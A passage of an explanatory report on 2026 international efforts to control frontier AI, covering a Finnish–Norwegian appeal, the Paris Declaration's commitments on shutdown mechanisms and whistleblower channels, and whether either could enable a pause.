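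Finland and Norway launched their own appeal on the day of the panel's warning. Aguirre counts 22 countries behind it, but the Finnish president's office counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya were among the countries that joined at the launch, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not.

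*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Of the three requests, this comes closest to a way to arrange a pause, since governments could meet there and agree to stop. As described, though, the institution could not order a halt itself, and the signatories have so far promised only to explore the idea.

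On 9 November nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed, although they had not joined the Finnish–Norwegian appeal at its launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results.

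A pause would need shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels. But the declaration does not specify what danger would oblige a company to use the shutdown mechanisms, and it sets no penalty for failing to. It also leaves the signatories to explore whether they need a joint mechanism for dealing with incidents.

The 24 countries behind the two texts have little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that less than a fifth of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 is outside the United States and China. The Netherlands and Japan could exert more influence through the chip-making machines they produce, but neither has offered to withhold them to bring about a pause.
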